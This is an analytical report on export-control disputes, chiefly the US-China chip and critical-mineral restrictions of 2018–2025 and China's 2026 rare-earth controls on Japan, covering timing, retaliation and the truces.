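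The pressure continued into the autumn, although it varied by material. In August, exports of rare-earth magnets to Japan were 17 percent lower than a year earlier, after a fall of 52 percent in July, while exports of unwrought tungsten were down 95 percent (China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue*, 2026). Yttrium, which manufacturers of chipmaking equipment and jet engines need, was among the worst affected. Customs figures reported by Kyodo and relayed by Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026) show that China exported 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide to Japan from January to September, compared with 887 tonnes a year earlier. Its total exports fell by only 26 percent, to 934 tonnes. By subtraction, exports to all other countries rose from about 375 tonnes to 916, so a general shortage can't explain the fall in exports to Japan.

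Japan hasn't retaliated in kind. It joined a Group of Seven pledge to rely on no single country for more than 60 percent of its rare earths by 2030. Its 2024 figure for rare-earth metals was 63 percent, so it has almost met that target already. But that average offers little protection when the 5 percent of a magnet's ingredients that is missing comes almost entirely from China. Companies have drawn down stocks and turned to scrap, which now provides about 70 percent of the raw material for Mitsubishi Materials' tungsten business.

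By late 2026 neither government had changed its position. The Korea Times reported in *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure* (2026) that Takaichi and President Xi shook hands at a summit in Shenzhen in November but held no talks. The United States had asked China to send more rare earths to Japan, partly because American manufacturers depend on Japanese suppliers.

China's stated aim has become harder for Japan to satisfy. In October a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the controls were meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and its attempts to acquire nuclear weapons (Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions*, 2026). Takaichi could retract a remark, but no single act would prove that Japan had given up remilitarising. The change may be a bargaining tactic, or Beijing may have come to value denying Japan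 the controlled goods for its own sake, and Japan can't easily tell which.

### Comparing the four

| Case | Specific demand | Way out through others | Did buyers return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | None; the aim was denial | Allies could seek exceptions | Trade reopened, but only after the Soviet collapse |
| China and Japan, 2010 | Release the captain; later, apologise and pay | WTO ruling on quotas, not on the stoppage | Mostly, though Japan kept new suppliers |
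| Japan and South Korea, 2019–23 | None that Japan admitted | US pressure and a WTO complaint, but no ruling | Most photoresist buyers never left; many hydrogen fluoride buyers did |
| China and Japan, 2026 | Retract the remark; later, a much broader aim | Watchlisted firms can apply for removal; US requests | Controls remain in force |

These cases can suggest explanations but can't test them. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and four cases can cover at most half. Two cases involve the same pair of countries, and Japan's experience in 2010 shaped its preparations for 2026, so the cases aren't independent. The selection also leaves out disputes in which a quiet threat worked or a government decided against a restriction. None of the four involved two equally powerful rivals repeatedly cutting off each other's essential supplies, so they are better evidence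 of how restrictions end than of how spirals begin.

Subject to that caution, a specific demand seems to help only if the sender stops after the target meets it. China made further demands after Japan released the captain. South Korea addressed Japan's official complaint, but Japan kept the controls until Seoul dealt with the dispute that Japan had said was unrelated.

Courts and third parties did more to contain the disputes than to resolve them. The WTO complaints gave Japan and South Korea an alternative to retaliation, and Seoul could suspend a complaint as a concession and revive it later. WTO complaints have been less useful since December 2019, when the organization's appeals body stopped working for lack of judges. A government that loses a case can now block the ruling by appealing. American pressure worked faster in November 2019, but the United States had influence over both Japan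 and South Korea. No outside country has similar influence over both the United States and China.

Whether buyers returned depended largely on whether they had found a working substitute. Korean chipmakers had tested and approved other sources of hydrogen fluoride by 2023, so they had little reason to switch back when the controls ended. They kept buying Japanese photoresist throughout because nobody else could make enough of the quality they needed.

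## Chip and mineral controls from 2018 to 2024

From 2018 to 2024, the United States introduced most of the measures in its technology dispute with China. China answered few of them with export restrictions, but in December 2024 it responded to a US measure with restrictions of its own within a day.

### How to read a sequence of moves

To judge whether an exchange is growing, an observer needs to record the same facts about every move: its date, the setting the government changed, the reason it gave, the rival's reply, how long the reply took, and whether the reply was smaller than, equal to or larger than the move. The announcement date is the best to use because a rival can respond before a rule takes effect.

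The size of a reply is its hardest feature to judge when one side restricts chips and the other restricts minerals. An observer can roughly gauge it by whether the reply stops trade or only requires a licence, and by how many goods it covers. The observer can also compare each Chinese reply with the one before it, as with Richardson's equations.

| US move | What it changed | Stated reason | Chinese reply | Delay | Size |
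|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE export ban, 15 April 2018 | One buyer, all US goods | False statements about sanctions breaches | No export restriction | – | Smaller |
| Huawei listing, 15 May 2019 | One buyer, licences | National security | Plan for a Chinese blacklist, with no names | 16 days | Smaller |
| Chip rules, 7 October 2022 | Chips and tools, whole country | Military modernisation | WTO complaint; Micron decision; gallium and germanium licences | 2, 7½ and 9 months | Smaller |
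| Revised chip rules, 17 October 2023 | Thresholds | Closing loopholes | Graphite licences | 3 days | Smaller |
| New package, 2 December 2024 | Memory chips, tools, about 140 listings | Limiting China's production of advanced chips | Announcement 46 | 1 day | Similar in kind |

The last two columns are partly guesswork, because a short delay doesn't prove that one move caused the other. China announced four new mineral controls in 2023 and 2024, and two of them came within three days after a major American chip rule. If Beijing had picked its dates at random, the chance of at least two landing in those six days would be about 1 in 2,500. That makes coincidence unlikely, although choosing the window after seeing the dates can make the probability look smaller than it should. If every batch of additions to the Entity List also counted as an American move, almost any Chinese announcement would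 come shortly after one.

Beijing may have already drafted a control and waited for an American rule as an occasion to issue it, so even a close match in timing may show only that the rule determined the date. China also had its own reasons to build a licensing system. The Carnegie Endowment traces China's mineral policy to a 1986 law and notes that a 2016 plan named gallium, germanium, graphite, antimony and rare earths as minerals in which China had an advantage. MOFCOM drafted the export control law in 2017, before the tariff war began.

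The table can also omit replies that a government never announces. In July 2018 the American chip company Qualcomm gave up a $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP because Chinese competition regulators hadn't approved it in time. The regulators may have been retaliating, but Beijing denied any connection with the trade dispute.

### ZTE: a ban with a way out

In 2017, ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, admitted to 380 violations of US export rules. It had built networks in Iran with American equipment and shipped goods to North Korea. ZTE agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, and BIS suspended a seven-year ban on American exports to the company as long as it kept to the settlement.

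In March 2018 ZTE admitted to BIS that it had lied in two letters about disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), ZTE had paid them bonuses instead. BIS activated the ban on 15 April. ZTE depended on American chips and halted its main operations within weeks.

According to Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce Announces Sanctions Deal with China's ZTE* (2018), President Trump announced on 13 May, against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials, that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast". Under a settlement in June, ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its entire board and senior leadership, and accept monitors chosen by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for ten years.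 BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) lifted the ban on 13 July, 89 days after it began. BIS can reimpose the ban if ZTE breaks the terms during its ten-year probation.

The Commerce Department said that the settlement was meant "to modify ZTE's behavior". It met most of Schelling's conditions for coercion: the demands were specific, the company could meet them, and relief followed promptly. But Trump had turned a law-enforcement case into a matter for presidents to bargain over. CSIS maintains that export controls were historically never bargaining chips and dates the start of the change to the Biden administration, but the ZTE case suggests that it began earlier.

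The ZTE case showed Beijing that depending on American chips was dangerous, since Washington had nearly closed a large Chinese company. But it also suggested that bargaining might work, because Washington relented after Xi asked for help.

### Huawei: from repeated reprieves to a wider rule

BIS added Huawei to the Entity List on 15 May 2019. Within days it issued a temporary licence that let the company's customers maintain existing networks and phones, and it renewed the licence until 13 August 2020, when it expired, according to Hogan Lovells' *US Department of Commerce tightens export control rules*. BIS replaced it with a narrow permanent permission for security research.

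Washington sent a confusing signal by granting short extensions for fifteen months. The extensions protected rural American phone companies that used Huawei equipment, so there was good reason to grant them even if Washington's purpose was to deny Huawei technology. But Trump said in May 2019 that a trade deal might include Huawei, and to anyone who took that seriously, each renewal looked like an offer to bargain. Meanwhile, Huawei had time to stockpile chips.

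The listing also left a large gap, because Huawei could still buy chips that foreign factories made with American technology. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule in May 2020 to stop this. In August it widened the rule again and listed another 38 Huawei affiliates. The US Department of Commerce justified these steps in *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* by citing the company's attempts to get around the controls. Unlike ZTE, Huawei had no published terms it could meet to end the restrictions, so by the summer of 2020 American policy toward it is better explained as denial than as coercion.

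China first responded formally 16 days later, on 31 May 2019, when MOFCOM said it would create a list of "unreliable entities", meaning foreign companies that harmed Chinese firms. It named no companies at the time. MOFCOM published rules for the list in September 2020 and first used it in February 2023, nearly four years after announcing it. The first companies listed were two American arms manufacturers that had sold weapons to Taiwan, a separate dispute from the one that had prompted the list.

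### The October 2022 rules

After targeting ZTE and Huawei individually, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to all of China on 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave China's military modernisation as the main reason, including its work on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and also cited the surveillance of its population. BIS argued that China had deliberately blurred the line between civilian and military industry, so exporters could no longer tell which goods were for weapons.

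A chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 and a data link of 600 gigabytes per second. Other parts of the package covered:

- factories in China that could make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, flash memory with 128 or more layers, or working memory at 18 nanometres or below
- supercomputers above a set computing power
- Americans who helped such factories, even if they supplied no American goods
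- foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List

BIS would normally refuse applications, but it promised case-by-case review for factories owned by American or allied companies. It also gave a temporary licence, valid until April 2023, to companies that assembled or tested chips in China for customers elsewhere.

Most of the rules took effect within two weeks, and some immediately. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) why it hadn't given companies longer to adapt. A six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire important chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers, an explanation that suggests the government was trying to deny China the technology.

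### Chips designed for the gap

A manufacturer could avoid the 2022 rule by keeping a chip below either of its two thresholds. Nvidia's A100 had a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992 and a data link of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia made the A800 for China with the same TPP but a link of 400 gigabytes per second. It also made the H800, a similarly modified version of its more powerful H100.

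BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping the test for data links. It kept the 4,800 threshold and added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Chips for data centres now fell into these groups:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
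| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS first |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS first |

For the notified chips, BIS has 25 days to decide whether to demand a licence.

The performance density limit stops manufacturers from avoiding the licence requirement by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. For example, a manufacturer could divide an 800-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 6,000 into two 400-square-millimetre chips, each with a TPP of 3,000, well below 4,800. But each half would still need a licence because its density would be 7.5, the same as the original's.

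The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) presented the density test as a way to "preempt future workarounds". Nvidia soon found a workaround with the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368 on a chip of 814 square millimetres, giving a density of 2.9. Its TPP was 32 points below the limit in the third row of the table, and its density was well below the limit in the fourth, so Nvidia could sell it without notifying BIS. The H20 stayed outside the controls until the letter of April 2025.

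Nvidia did nothing illegal. When a threshold is precise, companies know what they may sell, and some will design chips to stay just within it. BIS could have avoided this problem with a vague rule, but then neither exporters nor Beijing would have known where the limit was. The rules were already hard to follow. One commenter on the 2022 version told BIS that only a small group of experts could fully understand it. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation.

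BIS described the 2023 revision as maintaining an existing policy, and its purpose seems unchanged. The change was larger for Chinese buyers, because chips that had been legal for a year no longer were. The new rules also required licences for sales to Chinese companies' branches anywhere in the world. Buyers who stayed within the published limits had therefore gained about a year of supply, with no assurance of more.

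### China's replies from 2022 to 2024

China first responded to the October 2022 rules by filing a complaint with the World Trade Organization (WTO) that December. The complaint imposed no trade restrictions, and it had little chance of changing American policy because the WTO's appeals body was not functioning.

China responded with more effect in 2023. On 31 March its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, opened a security review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. On 21 May it said that Micron's products posed serious security risks and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. China had restricted purchases before. Until 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment, it mainly punished other countries through undeclared limits on imports such as Norwegian salmon and Australian wine. The Micron decision was public, but it did China little harm because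 buyers could get memory chips from South Korean and Chinese companies.

It is also uncertain what China was responding to with the Micron decision. The review began on the day Japan announced its own controls on chipmaking tools, and the decision came on the last day of a Group of Seven summit where leaders criticised economic coercion. The timing fits either event better than it fits the American rules of seven months earlier.

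China then introduced export controls on minerals. Global Trade Alert dates the announcements to 3 July 2023 for gallium and germanium, 20 October 2023 for graphite and 15 August 2024 for antimony. The first came three days after the Netherlands published its licensing rules for lithography machines, and the second came three days after the revised American chip rules. No comparable American rule preceded the antimony announcement. All three sets of controls required licences for exports to every country but did not ban them.

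Licensing reduced shipments at first, and some importers had trouble getting permission, but exports continued. The Carnegie Endowment describes the licences as "mapping tools" that showed Chinese officials where the minerals went and how much industries depended on them. Applicants have to identify the buyer and the use, so after a year of applications MOFCOM would know far more about which foreign factories a ban would hurt. But any licensing system collects such information, so collecting it doesn't prove that Beijing was planning a ban.

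In December 2023 China imposed an outright ban on exports of technology for making rare-earth magnets, rather than requiring licences. The Carnegie Endowment compares the ban with American restrictions on chipmaking machines, because both keep a rival from building its own supply. The ban affected few current buyers, but it protected a chokepoint that China might want to use later.

### Announcement 46

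On 1 December 2024, China's new regulation on dual-use exports took effect, with a single control list covering ten categories of goods. On 2 December, the United States announced new controls on chipmaking tools and on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. It also listed about 140 organisations, most of them Chinese. On 3 December, MOFCOM issued Announcement 46.

The terms of China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), read in translation, go well beyond the earlier licensing. The ministry banned mineral exports to the United States and dual-use sales to the US military, and threatened legal action against anyone, in any country, who passed such Chinese goods on to American buyers. According to Thomson Reuters' *China export ban of critical minerals to the US*, China had never before imposed so broad a ban on re-exports.

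The notice justifies the ban only by national security and international obligations such as non-proliferation, and doesn't mention the American package. A MOFCOM spokesperson quoted by the Global Times was more direct, accusing the United States of undermining trade rules and harming companies before setting out the new measures. The notice's wording would help China defend the ban as an ordinary security control, while the spokesperson's statement made clear to Washington that it was a reply.

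This reply was clearly larger than China's previous ones. It replaced licences with a ban, singled out one country, covered several materials at once and applied in third countries. Its size relative to the American package is harder to judge. Both sides used near-bans and tried to control foreign companies, but the minerals were niche products, and the Carnegie Endowment found the early effects modest. China suspended the clause on minerals in November 2025.

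A mineral export ban takes more than a day to draft. Orrick's *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024) told clients in November that China's Ministry of Commerce could ban certain exports to particular countries with the State Council's approval. But news reports had predicted the American package for weeks, so Beijing may have prepared the ban as a reply to that package without having planned it for years.

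### The small yard and the high fence

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, promised in 2022 that American controls would have a "small yard" and a "high fence", meaning that the United States would restrict only a few critical technologies, but strictly. If Beijing had believed him, it would have known roughly where the restrictions would stop and might have had less reason to prepare for a wider cutoff.

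Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, argues that the yard was never small. Sullivan also said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible, and he treated advanced computing, biotechnology and green technology, which together cover whole supply chains, as matters of national security. Triolo, a partner at an advisory firm, adds that nobody in the industry considered 16 or 14 nanometres advanced in 2022, when leading manufacturers had reached 7 and 5. This objection is reasonable because BIS had described its controls as focused on "key, cutting-edge technologies", although a government worried about weapons could have reason to restrict older chips, since many weapons use them.

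The two halves of Sullivan's policy were also hard to combine. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, speed grew about 2.8 times between October 2022 and December 2024, so a threshold that stays at 4,800 restricts a growing share of new products. BIS could raise the threshold to keep the yard small, but that would give up some of the lead. In 2023 it exempted chips below 4,800 that weren't designed or marketed for data centres, so that the controls wouldn't catch more consumer products over time.

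The Entity List grew much faster than the chip rules did. By CSIS's count, the United States added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year from 2014 to 2018 and 50 a year from 2019 to 2022. It added 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, more in that last year than in the nine years to 2022 combined. These figures overstate the growth of the technology dispute, because many of the companies were listed for helping Russia get around export controls. But Beijing and the Chinese companies that lost their American suppliers may not care much about that distinction.

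Supporters of the policy can reply that most trade with China stayed outside the controls. BIS made exceptions for consumer chips and foreign-owned factories, and advocates of tighter controls argue that computing power could decide future military balances, which would justify revising the rules as the technology changes. These arguments defend the individual rules better than they defend Sullivan's promise of a "small yard, high fence". Beijing had no way to check that statement of intent, because it came with no list of technologies that Washington would leave alone, and BIS could extend the controls whenever it liked and lose little by doing so.

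CSIS reports that critics expected the yard of restricted technologies to grow because of Chinese progress, wider American goals or tit-for-tat. China had retaliated little by late 2024, so tit-for-tat explains very little of the growth up to then. In Richardson's equations, most of that growth belongs in g, the term for restrictions the United States would have imposed even if China had imposed none.

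### Restraint or preparation?

China's response can be read as restraint or as preparation. On the first reading, it tolerated the loss of advanced chips for two years, complained to the WTO, and required licences for mineral exports it could have banned. Its reasons could have included fear of losing customers and foreign investors, or hope that Washington would stop. On the second reading, China lacked the laws, lists and information to use its chokepoints precisely, and retaliated once it had them. CSIS calls the 2023 licensing a preface to the later spiral, and Triolo thinks American controls pushed Beijing to get serious about its own export control system.

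The speed of Announcement 46 and the new regulation that took effect two days before it both support the second reading. But a lack of legal power can't fully explain why China's earlier response was mild. The 2020 law already allowed China to ban exports of a controlled good to a single country, so from December 2020 Beijing could have listed gallium and then stopped sending it to the United States, but it didn't do so for four years. The better explanation is that Beijing chose to hold back while it built the means to respond more forcefully.

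American officials could not have told at the time whether the government meant to hold back or was preparing to strike. The licences issued in 2023 were not evidence for either, because a government with either intention would have issued them. The ban on magnet technology was more informative, because a government that expected never to use its chokepoint would have had less reason to protect it.

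China's restraint also brought it no visible benefit. Each major American package was broader than the one before, as one would expect if Washington aimed to deny China the technology and Chinese conduct on minerals had little bearing on that aim. A government in China's position would learn that patience doesn't slow the restrictions and become more willing to test whether retaliation does. Even so, Announcement 46 left out rare earths, China's strongest chokepoint.

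## The two rounds of escalation in 2025

China waited only four months after Announcement 46 before restricting its rare earths, and it did so in response to tariffs. Relations were already getting worse by then. In February 2025 China answered a new 10 percent American tariff by requiring licences for exports of tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium. In March BIS added more than 50 Chinese organisations to the Entity List.

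### Tariffs, rare earths and the H20

On 2 April President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, including an extra 34 percent on Chinese goods. China imposed the same rate on American goods. Trump raised his rate to 84 percent on 8 April and to 125 percent the next day, according to China Daily (2025), and China matched both increases within days. Beijing then said it would ignore any further rise, because American goods could no longer sell in China at that tariff rate. After that, neither government could add much pressure with tariffs.

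China had already widened the dispute on 4 April by restricting rare earth exports. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025 of The Ministry of Commerce* (2025) requires a licence to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium or yttrium, as well as many alloys, compounds and magnets that contain them. It took effect the same day and covers every destination. Like Announcement 46, it cites only national security and international obligations as grounds. That week China also added 28 American companies to its export control list and 17 to its unreliable entity list, according to Luck and Gray's *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*.

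The H20 letter to Nvidia followed on 9 April. Officials gave a military reason for it, and it is unclear whether they also meant it as a reply to the rare-earth notice. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that ended that month, so the letter stopped a large, established trade.

### What the Geneva truce left out

On 12 May, after talks in Geneva, the two governments agreed to undo most of the April tariffs. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), each suspended 24 of the original 34 percentage points for 90 days and cancelled its later increases. China also promised to suspend or remove its "non-tariff countermeasures taken against the United States" since 2 April.

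The two sides could interpret that promise differently. China's rare-earth licensing began after 2 April and looked like a countermeasure, but on paper it applied to every country and was unrelated to the United States. On 14 May, according to the law firm White & Case, China said it would suspend its April listings of American companies for 90 days. It kept the licensing rule. The US government thought it had obtained more. The resumption of rare-earth exports had been a key American demand, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Seed Daily.

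The joint statement did not mention American export controls, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the deal added that "Other U.S. measures will remain in place." Washington could therefore issue new chip controls, and Beijing could keep deciding rare-earth licences case by case, without either clearly breaking the agreement.

### The guidance on Huawei's chips

The next day BIS warned companies around the world about using Chinese AI chips. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) relies on an existing rule that forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service a product if they know that its supply involved a breach of US export rules. BIS reasoned that any advanced Chinese chip probably depends on American design software, or on machines derived from American technology, so the designer would have needed a US licence to send the design to a factory,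 and the factory would have needed another to send back the finished chips. Anyone who used chips made without those licences risked fines or prison. BIS named three Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and made an exception for people who acquire a chip only to test what it can do.

Legally, BIS was only explaining its existing rules. But it addressed the warning to companies in the United States and abroad, so in principle a Chinese company could break American law by using a Chinese chip in China.

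The Commerce Department's first announcement warned against using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world". The department later removed that phrase and referred to the "risks" of using the chips, according to The Star's *China accuses US of undermining trade talks with warnings against Huawei chips* (2025). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that Beijing had objected through the channel for talks. The new wording didn't satisfy Beijing, which told Washington on 19 May to "correct its mistakes" and two days later threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce the guidance.

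CSIS reports that China stopped rare-earth exports entirely in mid-May, after the guidance. American officials gave a less drastic account at the time, with one saying in a Reuters report carried by Deccan Herald that China appeared to be moving slowly on the licences it had promised.

### Software, ethane and aircraft parts

The United States retaliated before it complained publicly. On 23 May BIS sent letters to Siemens, one of the three main suppliers of chip-design software, and to Enterprise Products Partners, a Texas company that exports ethane, a gas used to make plastics. Synopsys, another software supplier, received its letter on 29 May. BIS required licences for sales of both software and ethane to China, citing an unacceptable risk of military use in each case. It also suspended existing licences for machine tools and aviation equipment.

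The military reason for restricting ethane was hard to believe. The restriction was also expensive for the United States, since China had bought about 46 percent of American ethane exports in 2024, according to Enterprise Products Partners' *Form 8-K* (2025). Jim Teague, the company's co-chief executive, later complained that such restrictions "rarely hurt the intended target and often backfire" (Blum, 2025, *Trump-supporter CEO calls out administration’s ethane export ban to China*).

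On 30 May Trump wrote that China had "totally violated" the Geneva agreement. On 2 June MOFCOM made the same charge against the United States. Xinhua's *U.S. seriously undermines consensus reached during talks in Geneva* (2025) lists MOFCOM's complaints as the chip guidance, the halt in software sales and the cancellation of Chinese students' visas.

### The London settlement and the price of an H20 licence

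Negotiators met again in London and reached a settlement, which Trump announced on 11 June. The governments published no full text. According to CSIS, China agreed to issue rare-earth licences, and the United States agreed to lift its new controls and allow licensed H20 sales. CSIS says the United States also at least implied that it would hold off on further export controls. This addressed an issue that Geneva had left open, but nobody wrote down what counted as a new control.

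Both sides carried out the deal in stages. In late June BIS let ethane tankers load and anchor off China, but they still needed permission to unload (OPIS's *Enterprise Reveals Potential Easing of Curbs on Ethane Exports to China*). This let Washington show good faith while still keeping the cargoes from Chinese buyers. Washington lifted the ethane and software restrictions on 2 July, 40 days after the first letters.

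The H20 took longer. In July the US government assured Nvidia that it would grant licences, and Nvidia applied for them. In August officials said they expected 15 percent of the revenue in return. Some Chinese customers had received licences by 27 August, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Washington hadn't put the revenue share into any regulation, and that Nvidia thought paying it might expose the company to lawsuits. Meanwhile, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to answer questions about alleged security flaws in the chip.

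A 15 percent payment does not keep a chip out of a military supercomputer, so the arrangement weakened the reason the US government had given in April.

### The Affiliates Rule and China's answer

The summer was calmer. After a meeting in Stockholm, the two governments extended the tariff truce by 90 days from 12 August. In mid-September BIS listed more than 20 Chinese organisations, and China opened investigations into the American chip industry, but negotiators met in Madrid as planned.

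BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September, two weeks after those talks. It presented the rule as closing a loophole, because a listed company could otherwise keep buying American goods through a subsidiary. MOFCOM estimated that the rule covered thousands of Chinese companies. The rule also affected Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a listed Chinese owner, and the Dutch government took control of the company on 30 September. MOFCOM cited Dutch court documents as evidence that American officials had urged the Netherlands to replace Nexperia's Chinese chief executive so that the company could avoid the rule. MOFCOM's remarks are in Pekingnology's *MOFCOM's Q&A today on Bessent, Greer, APEC talks, Nexperia, etc* (2025).

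On 9 October China issued six export control notices at once, as Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) explains. They covered five more rare earths, the equipment and technology for processing them, lithium batteries and superhard materials. The most far-reaching was MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which applied to goods made outside China. Its main provisions were these:

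- A foreign company needed a Chinese permit to export certain magnets, magnet parts and coating materials if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value.
- It also needed one if it had made listed goods abroad with Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology.
- MOFCOM would normally refuse exports to foreign military users, to companies on its lists, and to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies.
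- It would decide case by case on goods for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below or memory with 256 or more layers, and for AI research with possible military uses.

Under the first provision, a $200 magnet assembly would have needed a permit if it contained 20 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium, or 0.1 percent of its value. The American threshold is usually 25 percent, although MOFCOM pointed out that it can be zero. The notice also resembled American rules in its 50 percent test for subsidiaries and its use of chip specifications.

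The next day Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff and export controls on all critical software. MOFCOM replied that China did not want a trade war but was "not afraid of it". On 14 October each country began charging port fees on the other's ships. Officials nevertheless held working-level talks on 13 October and prepared a truce in Kuala Lumpur later that month. Trump and Xi agreed to it in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

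### What the November truce suspended

The two governments suspended the main export control measures in the second week of November. The table shows the position after the suspension.

| | Suspended for about a year | Still in force |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Affiliates Rule, until 9 November 2026; port fees; 24 points of the April tariff | Chip and chipmaking rules of 2022–2024; existing Entity List entries; licence requirement for the H20; 10 points of the April tariff |
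| **China** | The six notices of 9 October, until 10 November 2026; the minerals clause of Announcement 46, until 27 November 2026; port fees; 24 points of its April tariff | Licensing of seven rare earths from April 2025; earlier licensing of gallium, germanium and other minerals; the ban in Announcement 46 on dual-use exports to US military users; 10 points of its April tariff |

BIS also removed a Chinese subsidiary of the American distributor Arrow Electronics from the Entity List, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025). The United States halved a separate 20 percent tariff linked to the fentanyl trade.

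In the paired suspensions, Washington gave up the Affiliates Rule, which had been in force for six weeks. Beijing gave up mainly a threat, because most of its October package hadn't started and the provisions on foreign-made goods would have applied only from 1 December. But that threat extended to manufacturers all over the world, so it may still have been the larger concession.

The deal also had the same ambiguity as the Geneva agreement. Washington said China's promise of general licences for American users effectively removed the Chinese controls. But the April licensing requirement remained, so Beijing could slow exports again without issuing a new rule.

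### Two accounts of who began

Washington blamed the April tariffs on China's unfair trade practices and the May escalation on China's failure to release rare earths. Beijing blamed the first round on the tariffs and the second on the chip guidance.

Washington and Beijing also disagreed about who started the autumn round. Washington said it began with China's rare earth export controls of 9 October. American officials said that they had proposed a call when they learned of the controls and that China had put it off, while MOFCOM said that it had notified Washington beforehand (Zhu (2025), in *Ministry reaffirms stance on rare earth export controls*). According to Beijing, the round began after the Madrid talks, when the United States introduced 20 hostile measures in just over 20 days, including the Affiliates Rule.

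The dates support Beijing's account, since an American move came first in April, May and September. But in the same set of answers, MOFCOM called the October rules "normal actions" to improve China's export control system and complained at length about American provocations. This weakens the account, because the provocations can't excuse the rules if the rules were routine.

### Misreadings and uncoordinated agencies

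Beijing does not seem to have simply misread the Ascend guidance. An honest misunderstanding was possible, because the guidance restated existing law and appeared at a very sensitive moment. But Beijing's description of its reach was largely accurate, and the softer wording, which should have helped if Beijing had misread the guidance, did not. Beijing may still have been wrong about the motive, if BIS was thinking about enforcement and not about the trade talks.

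There is a better case that Washington misread Beijing. Under MOFCOM's limit of 45 working days, an exporter who applied on the first working day after 4 April could still have been waiting in the second week of June. So slow approvals alone couldn't show bad faith when Trump made his accusation on 30 May. But an overworked office still approves some applications, so this explanation fails if CSIS is right that exports stopped entirely after the guidance. Monthly approval figures from MOFCOM could settle the question, but outsiders don't have them.

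Poor coordination might explain why the American moves came at such bad times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer represented Washington in the Geneva process, while BIS is part of the Commerce Department. BIS could have spent months preparing a rule and then issued it without considering the talks. Proof that the White House approved the timing of the guidance or the Affiliates Rule would count heavily against this explanation.

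An accident can't explain the May letters, in which BIS restricted chip-design software and ethane, two unrelated products that China needed, on the same day. Reuters reporters Somasekhar and Freifeld reported that the restrictions followed American complaints about slow rare-earth shipments. China's October rules look even less accidental, because the State Council had approved them.

### Did each side hit back too hard?

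The United States raised its tariffs by 34, 50 and then 41 percentage points. China matched each increase exactly, so disproportionate Chinese retaliation can't explain the escalation. After China matched the first increase, the United States responded with a larger one, and tariffs then became too high for further increases to matter.

Export controls clearly grew when each government's moves are compared with its own earlier ones, as in the Richardson equations. China required licenses for seven rare earths in April and twelve in October, when it also extended the controls to foreign-made goods. The United States sent letters to a few companies in May, then issued a rule covering thousands in September.

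Beijing could answer that it was responding to 20 American measures rather than one. That count seems high. A weekly bulletin from a Shenzhen city trade office, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2025), lists the American actions of those weeks, including sanctions on networks trading in Iranian weapons and gas that named Chinese companies and individuals. American officials probably saw those sanctions as Iran policy. If each government counts everything that hurts it but leaves out the harm it caused while pursuing other goals, both can believe they are only matching the other's actions.

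The October package also contains evidence against over-matching. The equipment notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告 2025 年第 56 号* (2025), specifies the size of the kilns it covers, from 1.8 by 20 metres to 4.6 by 80. Officials are unlikely to have drafted six notices in such detail in the ten days after the Affiliates Rule, especially as eight of those days were a national holiday. Beijing had probably prepared most of the package earlier. If so, the package's size reflects what China had ready, and the Affiliates Rule mainly explains its timing.

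### A search for the upper hand

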